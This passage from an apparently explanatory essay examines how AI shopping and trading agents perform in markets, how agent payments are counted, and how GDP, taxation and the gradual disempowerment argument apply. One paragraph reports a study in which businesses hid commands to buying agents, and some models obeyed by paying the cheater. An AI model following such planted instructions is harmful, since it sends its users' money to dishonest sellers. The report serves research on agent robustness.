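Pairs that bargained made more trades than agents facing sellers' fixed prices but produced less surplus. Their average trade was worth about a third less, which suggests that the wrong pairs were often trading. The top and bottom rows differ by 32 percentage points even though the agents were the same, so whoever writes a market's rules can greatly affect its results.

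People may still do better under some of these rules. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compared AI agents with human traders in double auctions. The agents' markets were worse at settling at the point where supply matches demand.

### Microsoft's simulated restaurants

Shopping is more complex than trading under laboratory rules, because an agent first has to find out who sells what. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated the whole process. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses that sold either Mexican food or building work. Each customer wanted one to three items plus one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, ask about prices and extras, receive proposals and pay for one.

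The experimenters invented the customers, so they could also set what each purchase was worth. A customer's gain was:

gain = value × fit − price

A customer's gain is the value of the purchase times *fit*, minus the price paid. *Fit* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is set at twice the average price of the items. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, it is worth $22 to a customer who wants it with live music. She gains $12 if she buys it for $10 at a restaurant with a band, and loses $8 if she buys it for $8 at a restaurant without live music.

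The study adds up these gains to measure consumer welfare. Unlike allocative efficiency, this measure leaves out the businesses' surplus, so it rises even when a lower price only moves money from a restaurant to its customer. The result also depends on the assumed values. If nine purchases in ten fit and every plate costs $11, customers get 80% of the possible gain when a plate is worth $22 to them, but 40% when it is worth $13.20, even though the agents make the same mistakes.

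Bansal and colleagues compared the agents' results with those of simple rules and with the best possible result, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all her needs. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading companies' models did better than choosing at random among businesses with the right menu, and better than choosing the cheapest of them. When the software gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents were reasonably good at talking to sellers and comparing details, but had more trouble finding the right sellers.

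When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

#### Taking the first offer

The agents strongly preferred whichever proposal arrived first and rarely chose the third. The strength of this preference varied by model and type of business. It was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In some cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time.

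Accepting the first proposal does a customer no harm if the proposals are equally good, but the customer loses out when a better one arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why long search results lead to worse outcomes, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. They also expect businesses to respond by investing in faster replies instead of better food. Their simulation couldn't show this because its agents didn't learn from earlier rounds.

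A marketplace could remove most of the advantage of replying quickly by holding all proposals for a minute and then delivering them together. The agent might still favour whichever one it reads first, so the marketplace would also have to shuffle them, which would at least stop restaurants from gaining by being quick.

#### False claims and hidden instructions

Some businesses in the simulation cheated in their descriptions. They claimed awards they hadn't won, invented customer reviews, spread food-poisoning scares about competitors or hid commands to the buying agent in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the most aggressive hidden commands. GPT-4o and two small open models often responded to such commands by sending every payment to the cheating business.

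The manipulation test counted payments, so it doesn't show how much customers lost. A hidden command that moves an order between two equally good restaurants transfers money from the honest owner to the dishonest one. Total surplus falls when the dishonest owner's food is worse, and probably also over time if honest restaurants find that quality no longer brings in orders. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may be harder to manipulate, but dishonest owners can also write better commands.

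*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared AI agents with the people in a 2011 experiment on markets where the seller knows more than the buyer, as a car mechanic does. In one version of the market, AI buyers traded 98.5% of the time and human buyers 88%, yet AI buyers earned only about 1.3 per round in the experiment's currency, while human buyers earned 2.2. When the agents had "efficiency-loving" preferences, AI buyers earned between 4.9 and 6.4 across the four versions, compared with 0.9 to 2.6 for human buyers. The goals that people give their agents can therefore matter more to buyers' earnings than how often the agents trade.

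### The race to trade first

Stock exchanges have long had their own problem with speed. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00. The price of index futures jumps and the shares are now worth £10.02, so the offer is *stale*. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while ten other firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order arrives first, the firm that sent it makes £20 and the market maker loses £20. If all eleven firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one in eleven chance of cancelling in time.

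The £20 is a transfer, but market makers widen their spreads to cover such losses, so a pension fund pays more to trade and some worthwhile trades don't happen. Firms also spend money on faster connections to win the races. If every firm speeds up equally, each is as likely to win as before, and the money has bought nothing useful.

#### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race to trade faster on market design, because exchanges trade continuously and serve whoever arrives first. Prices that normally move together, such as those of two funds that track the same index, stop doing so over very short periods, and firms can earn a nearly riskless profit by trading at the price that lags. According to Budish's slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, faster trading hasn't competed this profit away, so the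 incentive to get faster remains.

Budish and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at one price. (Their 2013 draft suggested one second.) A firm that is ten millionths of a second faster than the market maker with the stale offer would benefit only if the news broke in the last ten millionths of a second before an auction. With auctions every tenth of a second, that is one time in 10,000. If several firms did try to buy in the same auction, they would have to outbid one another until the price reached about £10.02, so the market maker would sell at a fair price.

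This design is a fast version of the call market, where the AI agents in *Artificial Institutions* came closest to the largest possible surplus. The agents in that experiment didn't compete on speed, but an agent that would otherwise take the first offer can't do so when all the offers arrive together.

#### Counting the races

Economists had trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data show only the winner's trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the data as 2.2 billion messages covering FTSE 350 shares on 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

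Races occurred about once a minute in each FTSE 100 share, or roughly 500 times a trading day, and most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, according to the version published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses.

An average race is worth only about half a *tick*, the smallest step by which a price can move. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races together work like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or $50 on a $1 million order. They calculate that a market design without races would reduce the cost of immediate trading by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

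The $5 billion is an extrapolation from one exchange in 2015, and it measures the prize for winning races rather than the loss to society. Winning firms keep part of the prize. Society loses only the trades that higher costs discourage and the money firms spend on speed. If firms compete hard for the prize, they could end up spending most of it.

Defenders of fast trading reply that it also narrows spreads, and there is good evidence for that. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's move to automated quotes in 2003 and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies' stocks. A market maker whose software can update its quotes quickly runs less risk and can offer better prices.

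The two findings are compatible because software can make trading much cheaper than it was when people posted the quotes, while races keep it about a fifth more expensive than it needs to be. Slowing down only the market makers would be a mistake because they would lose more races and widen their spreads. Batch auctions would slow everyone by up to a tenth of a second, which hardly matters to a pension fund. But an exchange that adopted them alone might lose business to exchanges that still trade continuously, so regulators may have to coordinate the change.

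### Payments that look like trade

Measuring surplus is hard, and counting payments is easy. The early growth of x402 shows what can go wrong with the easy method.

In autumn 2025 a project called PING used x402 to sell a *meme coin*, a digital token whose value rests on its popularity. Anyone who sent a small payment in USDC received newly created tokens. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* names PING as a main source of x402's first surge in payments. During the surge, DL News reported almost a million x402 payments in a week, worth only $1.1 million in total.

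A PING buyer hopes to sell the tokens for more than she paid, so one person's profit is mostly another's loss. She may enjoy the gamble, but her payment isn't evidence that an AI agent found anything useful. Hodge found that x402 commerce kept changing. Much of the commerce that could be identified in late 2025 was speculation. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract, and in the middle of the year AI services returned through a service that routes agents' payments.

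Reported totals for 2026 differ by far more than growth could explain.

| Who reported it | Period | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoinist | 30 days to May | $1.1 million | Payments recorded by the tracking site x402scan |
| iProUP | 30 days in July | $24 million | About 75 million payments |
| Bitquery | August | $2.6 billion | Every payment of the same technical form on five blockchains |
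| Bitquery | August | $57,000 | The part it attributes to agents on Base and Polygon |
| Hodge | A typical month | $5,000 to $11,000 | Payers that behave like AI agents |

Almost nine-tenths of Bitquery's $2.6 billion passed through one *bridge*, a program that moves money from one blockchain to another. Someone who moves their own dollars this way buys only the transfer. Bitquery attributes seven-tenths of the payments it counted in August to agents, but those payments average less than half a cent.

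The $24 million looks doubtful. It would be nearly half of everything Hodge found over sixteen months. A CryptoRank report citing December data attributes the same total to the protocol's own website, but says one analytics firm found just over $3 million for the same 30 days and another found under $2 million. The July figure may be an old number that people kept repeating.

Some payments are made only to raise the transaction count. When a payment costs a tenth of a cent to process, a project can send itself a million of them for $1,000 and appear busy. Copper's *Opening bell*, a newsletter from a crypto custody firm, traces 44% of one widely quoted total to wallets on Base that paid themselves in a single month. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that a filter built by Artemis classed an average of 63.94% of x402 payments as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026,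 and 90.21% on the worst day. Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret so that cheats can't work around it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking it. Outside x402, Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial' Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports a Columbia University study, then not yet peer-reviewed, that found about 25% of three years' trading on the prediction market Polymarket to be artificial.

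Payments of $1 or more grew from 49% to 95% of x402's value on Base, according to Crowdfund Insider. Chainalysis takes this as a sign of more serious use, but a few large payers could also have caused it, since most of the money in early 2026 went through one contract.

Better filters would help, but they can remove only payments that weren't purchases. The cafés whose agents took the first offer made three real purchases from three separate makers, so after any such filter their market would still show more purchases and higher total spending than the efficient market.

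### Measures that need people's valuations

Four measures would show more than payment counts do, and each needs some information about what goods are worth to the people who want them:

- *The share of possible surplus that agents achieve.* Researchers can run the agents in a test market and promise each participant a fixed sum for every item she obtains. They then know the valuations in advance, because they set them.
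- *The value lost to wrong choices.* A platform can show a random sample of users the offers their agents saw, and ask which one they would have picked and how much more it was worth to them.
- *The value of trades that didn't happen.* This takes a log of the offers agents refused, along with what the buyer would have paid and what the item cost the seller.
- *Who gets the gains.* A platform can assign stronger and weaker agents at random, as Project Deal did, and compare their users' surplus as well as the prices they got.

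People may not answer honestly when asked what they would pay, but a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964 gives them a reason to. Suppose the most the granola maker would pay for a photograph is $20, and she says so. A computer then picks a price at random. If it picks $13, she buys the photograph for $13, and if it picks $23, she doesn't buy it. If she had said $15, she could have missed the chance to buy it at $17, and if she had said $25, she could have had to pay $23 for something worth $20 to her. Her best answer is therefore the truth, though people sometimes misunderstand the rules and need a few practice rounds.

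Shops often vary their prices at random to estimate what buyers would pay without asking them. If 60 shoppers in 100 buy a picture at $12 and 30 in 100 buy it at $16, about 30 in 100 value it between $12 and $16. This works less well when agents do the shopping, because it measures the price limits in their instructions. Those limits may be well below what the agents' principals would pay, so someone still has to ask the principals.

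Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want, though they treat the net effect on welfare as an open question that only data can settle. Each week, an agent could ask its principal to value one purchase it has already made. The answers would be sensitive, since a picture library that knew the granola maker would pay $20 could stop offering her the $12 price. The answers should go to a researcher or regulator who sells nothing, and the agent shouldn't reveal them while it bargains.

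## Judging an economy in which machines do most of the trading

A researcher can ask the granola maker what one photograph was worth to her, but can't ask that about every purchase in a country. People mostly judge a whole economy by gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year. GDP leaves out most trade between businesses, so payments between software agents inflate it much less than they inflate a count of transactions.

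### Nine dollars of sales, five dollars of output

Suppose a farmer sells oats to a mill for $1, the mill sells oat flakes to a granola maker for $3, and the granola maker sells a bar to a customer for $5. Sales total $9, but the customer has one $5 bar. Its price already covers the oats, the milling and the granola maker's work, so the $9 total counts the oats three times.

GDP therefore counts only *final output*, meaning goods and services bought for use rather than as inputs to something else sold. Statisticians can reach the same $5 by adding up what each seller contributes, which is $1 from the farmer, $2 from the mill and $2 from the granola maker. A course on national accounts by van de Ven (2022) gives the identity that keeps the two kinds of purchase apart:

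production + imports = consumption + investment + exports + intermediate consumption

Intermediate consumption means the inputs that businesses use up. The example has no foreign trade or investment, so the identity reads $9 = $5 + $4. GDP is production minus intermediate consumption, or $5.

Now suppose two trading agents get between the mill and the granola maker. The first buys the flakes for $3 and sells them to the second for $3.20, and the second sells them to the granola maker for $3.40. Total sales rise 73% to $15.60, but the customer still pays $5 for the same bar. The granola maker loses 40 cents to the agents' owners.

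Extra trades between agents help households only if they change what households get. For example, the agents might find a seller a cheaper supplier, and she might cut her price from $5 to $4.50. GDP at that year's prices would fall by 50 cents for each sale, although the customer is better off. This is why statisticians remove price changes when they measure growth.

Most x402 payments seem to be for inputs such as data and computing time, so they would count toward GDP only through the final goods those inputs help produce. A payment for data would count directly if a person's agent bought her a weather forecast for a picnic. Stock trading mostly doesn't count, because a share sale transfers something that already exists. GDP includes only what brokers and market makers earn from it.

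### Where GDP still misleads

GDP values a purchase at its price, whether or not the buyer wanted it. If an agent mistakenly licenses a picture of a chocolate cake for the granola maker's family album, GDP includes the $12. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents' shared mistakes can cause prices to stop reflecting what people want. Their warning also applies to GDP, which uses those prices to add up what an economy makes.

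Free services cause the opposite error. An agent that is free to its user and saves her two hours a week adds almost nothing to GDP, though advertisers may pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2020) argue that advertising spending is an inadequate measure of the value households get, and that GDP will become a worse guide to households' real consumption as free goods spread.

Investment is a larger problem for GDP in an economy of machines. GDP treats a new server as final output, although no household consumes it. That usually makes sense, because a company buys servers when it expects customers to pay for what they do. But suppose a company builds $100 of servers a year for agents that serve only other agents, to replace the $100 of servers that wear out. GDP includes that $100 every year, even though households never get anything from the servers.

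*Net domestic product* subtracts the wear, so it would correctly show zero. But if the company builds $150 worth of machines a year and $100 worth wears out, net domestic product includes the other $50, even if the extra machines never do anything for a person.

GDP also doesn't measure how income is distributed. Suppose nine households earn $50,000 each and a tenth earns $550,000, for a total of $1 million. If the nine drop to $48,000 each and the tenth rises to $768,000, total income grows by 20% while the typical household's income falls by 4%.

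### Measures closer to households

Household consumption leaves out spending on servers, so it comes closer than GDP to measuring what people get. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts American consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. If that share fell for decades while the economy grew, more of the economy's output would be going to machines and governments. An investment boom can also lower the share for a few years, and households may consume more later as a result. Average consumption doesn't show how consumption is divided among households, so it needs to be read alongside a measure such as *median income*, the income of the household in the middle.

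*Labour's share* is the part of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, though other measures show a decline in recent decades. Total pay can rise even as labour's share falls. If output triples while the share halves from 60% to 30%, total pay rises by half. And if households own the machines, their incomes can hold up even when little of that income comes from work.

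None of these measures captures free services. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, propose adding consumers' benefits from new and free goods to the usual figures. They measure these benefits with choice experiments in which honest answers are in people's interest. A researcher might offer participants $20 to give up a service for a month and hold some of them to their choices. The answers show how much money would make up for losing the service.

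The method also uses a *reservation price*, the lowest price at which nobody would buy a good. It treats a new good as if it had been available the year before at its reservation price, and counts the drop to its actual price as a gain. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 draft, Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and better smartphones added about 0.63. Over ten years, 0.63 points a year compounds to about 6.5%.

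Such estimates would be especially useful for free AI agents, but they could overstate the gains where agents compete. Someone might want $50 to give up an agent that buys concert tickets quickly, because other people's agents would then get the tickets first. If everybody gave theirs up, the same number of people would see the concert, so adding up each person's $50 would overstate the agents' benefit to society.

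### What the 2025 revision changes

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for compiling GDP and related figures. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new version in 2025. According to SIAP's *Introduction to the 2025 System of National Accounts (2025 SNA)* (2026), the new version keeps the basic framework of the 2008 one, so final output remains the core of GDP. ISWGNA (2024), the United Nations working group that oversees the accounts, recommended making net domestic product the "conceptually preferred" measure of growth, for use alongside GDP.

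The new standard also subtracts the depletion of natural resources from net domestic product, treating it as a cost of production much like the wear on a machine (Singh, 2025). If a country burned its own gas to power data centres, the lost gas would reduce net domestic product. This makes net domestic product a better measure of growth that uses things up, though it still includes machines that serve only machines.

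Another change could make agents' activity more visible in GDP. A United Nations summary lists twelve proposed conceptual changes, four of which affect GDP or net domestic product, and the first is to treat data as an asset. If a firm spent $100 compiling data it will use for years, statisticians would record the data as investment instead of counting the cost among the firm's inputs. GDP would rise by about $100 even if only agents used the data. A 2025 conference session listed by the International Statistical Institute (2025) included experimental estimates of data assets from Germany and estimates from Statistics Canada.

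The revision does more to measure distribution. Japan's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) describes additional accounts that show how income and wealth are spread across households, and others that go beyond the usual limits of GDP to cover unpaid work at home. Each country decides which of these to compile. Finance Middle East, citing the IMF, expects countries to adopt the new standards by 2029–2030. Agent trade could grow fast for several years before the better figures arrive.

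### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Better statistics would help people notice if the economy stopped serving them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen, without any AI system seizing power, because markets have served people partly out of need for them. Their argument has six steps:

1. *The economy, the state and culture mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees it.* People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for their own gain, and because the customers earn money by working too. Markets have also supplied things that most people find abhorrent, such as trafficked human beings.
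2. *People keep these systems in line in two ways.* They act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence simply because the systems can't run without their work and spending. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind is easy to underrate, because nobody has seen an economy without it.
3. *Systems that need people less will drift away from what people want.* If AI replaces workers, money stops flowing mainly to them. They buy less, so firms have less reason to make what they want, and a strike has little force against a firm that can operate without them.
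4. *Where a system already rewards harm, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.* The pricing programs that kept prices high in Calvano and colleagues' simulations are a small example, since high prices were profitable and the programs found them.
5. *Trouble in one system spreads to the others.* Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against rules that would stop them, as the tobacco industry did with its own rules.
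6. *If all the systems drift together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events.* In the worst case, they might be unable to secure food and shelter.

On this argument, the outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and the evidence on approval costs makes this plausible. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human workers but not for software. Once people expect software to do a job, fewer will train for it, so employers will need the software even sooner.

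#### Poorer, or only less important?

Kulveit and colleagues separate *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose households consume $70 of an economy's $100. If the economy grows to $1,000 and they consume $140, they have twice as much, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%. Many people would happily accept that, but Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss because people could no longer direct most of the economy's resources toward their own ends.

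Rising prices could turn relative decline into absolute decline, because machines and people both need land and electricity. Suppose a household earns $60,000 and spends half of it on housing, food and power. Its income then doubles to $120,000, and everything else it buys halves in price. If housing, food and power triple in price, its old purchases cost $105,000, and the household is still ahead. If they quadruple in price, the same purchases cost $135,000, and the household can no longer afford them.

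The argument depends most on its third step, which is uncertain. Earlier machines displaced workers from particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it could also do nearly any new cognitive task. Restrepo's model of wages supports part of this, since labour's share of income shrinks toward zero, but workers keep their pay. For the argument to hold, prices or politics must also change to people's disadvantage.

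*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled, or a serious accident led governments to restrict AI, people would have more time to respond.

Owners of capital might also resist the drift. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models how AI could hurt them as well as workers by shrinking the middle class that buys mass-produced goods. They would then share an interest in keeping customers solvent. But a single firm can do little about it. The granola maker, for example, would get back in sales only a tiny fraction of any raise she gave her staff. Firms that sell mainly to machines wouldn't face this loss of customers.

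### Ownership, taxes and votes

Pensioners are the best everyday evidence against the argument that markets won't provide for people whose labour firms don't need. Markets supply pensioners with food, holidays and medicine because they have savings and pensions and they vote. In principle, a whole population could live this way. But today's pensions depend partly on workers who pay taxes and expect pensions themselves, so pensioners don't prove that the arrangement would survive without workers.

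#### Owning the machines

If households own the firms that profit from AI, they can keep buying goods and services after they stop working. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, discuss several ways to arrange this. A *sovereign wealth fund*, which is a public investment fund, could buy shares in AI companies. *Universal Basic Capital* would give such shares directly to individuals. Under a *windfall clause*, a company promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits.

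Public stakes in companies are appealing because they work like insurance. Suppose a government buys 10% of a company that earns $20 billion a year, so the public's share of the profit is $2 billion. If AI raises the profit to $500 billion, the public's share grows to $50 billion just as wages come under pressure. In a country of 340 million people, that is about $147 per person a year, so one stake in one company can't replace anybody's salary. The government would also have to buy before the share price reflects the rise in profit.

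Owning shares in a company may not give people control over it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as it progressed. People whose agents choose all their investments might similarly have a claim on profits without much say in what the companies do.

#### What to tax when wages shrink

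Korinek and Lockwood calculate how much a tax on wages could raise as labour's share falls. A higher rate raises more from each hour but leads people to work less. With *s* as labour's share and *ε* as a measure of how strongly people's hours respond to pay, the most it can raise, as a share of output, is:

*s* / (1 + *ε* × *s*)

The table applies their formulas with *ε* set to 0.5, an illustrative value.

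| Labour's share of income | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American governments now collect about 25% of GDP in tax. If wages fell to 30% of GDP, raising the same amount from wages alone would require an almost prohibitive tax rate of about 83%. Even a 100% tax would fall short if wages fell to 10% of GDP.

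Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting to taxes on consumption. A 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, since either way someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods. A consumption tax therefore reaches people who live off shares as well as those who work. A tax on the ordinary return from saving, by contrast, would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all American tax revenue. That rate is high but not unthinkable, and many countries already have a value-added tax to build on. Very high rates would encourage evasion and push people to do more for themselves at home.

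Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when a household buys them, because a tax on every sale grows with the number of sales. A 10% tax on every sale would raise 90 cents from the original chain of sales and $1.56 from the one with two trading agents, though both end in the same $5 bar. It would also lead businesses to merge to avoid taxable sales. A 10% tax on the final sale would raise 50 cents in both cases. A tax on *tokens*, the units of text that language models process, would therefore suit chatbot subscriptions but not an agent's purchases for a business. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave taxes on computing hardware for later, because such taxes discourage investment.

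They make an exception for *rents*, which are returns above what is needed to get someone to supply something. Nobody makes more land because its price rises, so a government can tax the income from land heavily without shrinking the supply. The same holds for radio frequencies and perhaps for unique datasets or monopoly profits, though it is hard to tell a monopoly's profit from a fair reward for a risky investment.

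#### Taxing an owner that doesn't consume

Consumption taxes would fail if AI systems came to own most capital and reinvested or spent almost everything on their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which one AI entity owns all capital, and people get only what the government takes from it in tax. If the government takes too much, less capital is left to grow, and there is less to tax the next year.

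In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. The tax applies to what remains after that year's growth and the entity's own spending. Suppose $100 of capital grows to $120 after that spending. A 4% tax gives people $4.80 and leaves $115.20 to grow, so their income rises by about 15% a year. A 10% tax gives them $12 at first, but their income then grows by only 8% a year, and after about 14 years it falls below what the 4% tax would provide. Under other assumptions about how people value future consumption, the best rate is about 11%.

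The model takes for granted a government strong enough to tax an entity that owns everything, which is precisely what Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

#### Whether votes would be enough

One concern about redistribution is that it moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that lives on taxes from ordinary workers has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it lived on taxes from AI companies instead, it would no longer need to, and citizens who depended on its payments would have little leverage over it. Proponents of this argument compare such a government to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their people.

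The comparison with oil-rich economies is informative but inconclusive. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. Institutions that existed before the money arrived seem to help a great deal, though both places still needed workers. That is a reason to set up public funds and consumption taxes while workers still have bargaining power. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) describes the history of tax as somewhat encouraging, because governments introduced income taxes and value-added taxes in response to major economic shifts, though sometimes late.

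Kulveit and colleagues favour progressive taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect these measures to work mostly as stopgaps, because they all give up some economic value, which creates a reason to avoid them. Countries that refuse to adopt them could also grow faster than those that do.

### Whose welfare counts

Everything so far has judged the economy by what it does for people, but some researchers study agent economies in their own right. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) define an agent economy as a system of production, exchange and institutions that changes what the agents can do next.

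One experiment ran 24 small worlds, each with six AI agents, for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy" and used 3 units a day, plus a little more each time it called its language model. An agent that ran out stopped for good, and one that earned nothing would run out within 13 days. Agents could earn more only by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Nobody told them how to organise the work.

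Economic relations appeared anyway. Agents lent one another energy, and some offered puzzles in exchange for votes. Zhang and Shang tested the effect of a leader's power in 12 of the worlds. The agents elected a leader in all 12, but the leader assigned the puzzles in only half of them, and the system assigned them at random in the rest. Access to work and energy was more unequal when the leader assigned the puzzles, though fewer days passed with puzzles unassigned. In four other worlds, energy had no effect on whether agents kept running. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1, but agents still competed for access to the puzzles.

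Zhang and Shang judge their economy by whether agents can keep operating and how equally they share the means to do so. They don't claim that the agents have any welfare. The result looks different when judged by its benefit to people, because the puzzles the agents solved came from Google's public archive of contest challenges, and a checker already held the answers. Across 12 worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles with more than 18,000 model calls. Although the economy had jobs, loans and elections, it provided nothing to households apart from any value as research.

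If only human welfare counts, an agent that runs out of money is a loss only to the people who relied on it, and inequality among agents matters only if it makes their owners unequal or lets a few firms control a market. Machines that serve other machines are then worth building only if they eventually improve someone's life, through things people use or other things they care about, including a say in how society runs.

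The assumption also affects tax. Korinek and Lockwood give the AI entity's spending no weight. If that spending counted, the best tax in their model would be lower, since a smaller tax leaves the entity more to spend later. Whether AI systems can have welfare is an open question, but an agent's need for energy is poor evidence that it has welfare, since a car needs petrol too.

### Which numbers to watch

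Brynjolfsson (2025) presents GDP-B as part of a "dashboard" of measures, which suits this problem because any single number can mislead. If labour's share of income falls while median income rises, people may be living comfortably off ownership or public payments. If household consumption rises but its share of GDP falls for many years, the economy may fit what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Falling median income alongside fast GDP growth would be a clearer warning. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's part in the economy, including how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

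| Indicator | What it shows | What it misses | Do data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or value of agent payments | How busy agents are | Whether anyone gained, and double counting along a chain | Yes for public blockchains, but with many artificial payments |
| GDP | Final output | Free services, wear on machines, distribution | Yes, usually every quarter |
| Net domestic product | Output after replacing what wore out | Whether new machines will ever serve people | Yes after depreciation; figures that also subtract depletion depend on countries adopting the 2025 SNA |
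| Household consumption per person | What people buy | Free services and who does the consuming | Yes, usually every quarter |
| Median household income | How the middle household is doing | The poorest households, wealth and free services | Yes in most rich countries, from yearly surveys |
| Labour's share of income | How much the economy pays for work | Income from ownership and public payments | Yes, but measures disagree, partly over the self-employed |
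| GDP-B | Benefits of new and free goods | Races in which one person's gain is another's loss | Only estimates for particular goods, such as Facebook |
| Distribution of income and wealth across households | Who gets the gains, including from ownership | Influence over decisions | In some countries; optional under the 2025 SNA |
| AI's share of GDP | How much output comes from AI rather than people or other machines | Whether people own the AI and benefit from it | No standard series |
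| Spending by AI systems without supervision | How much buying people have handed over | Whether the purchases match what people want | No standard series |
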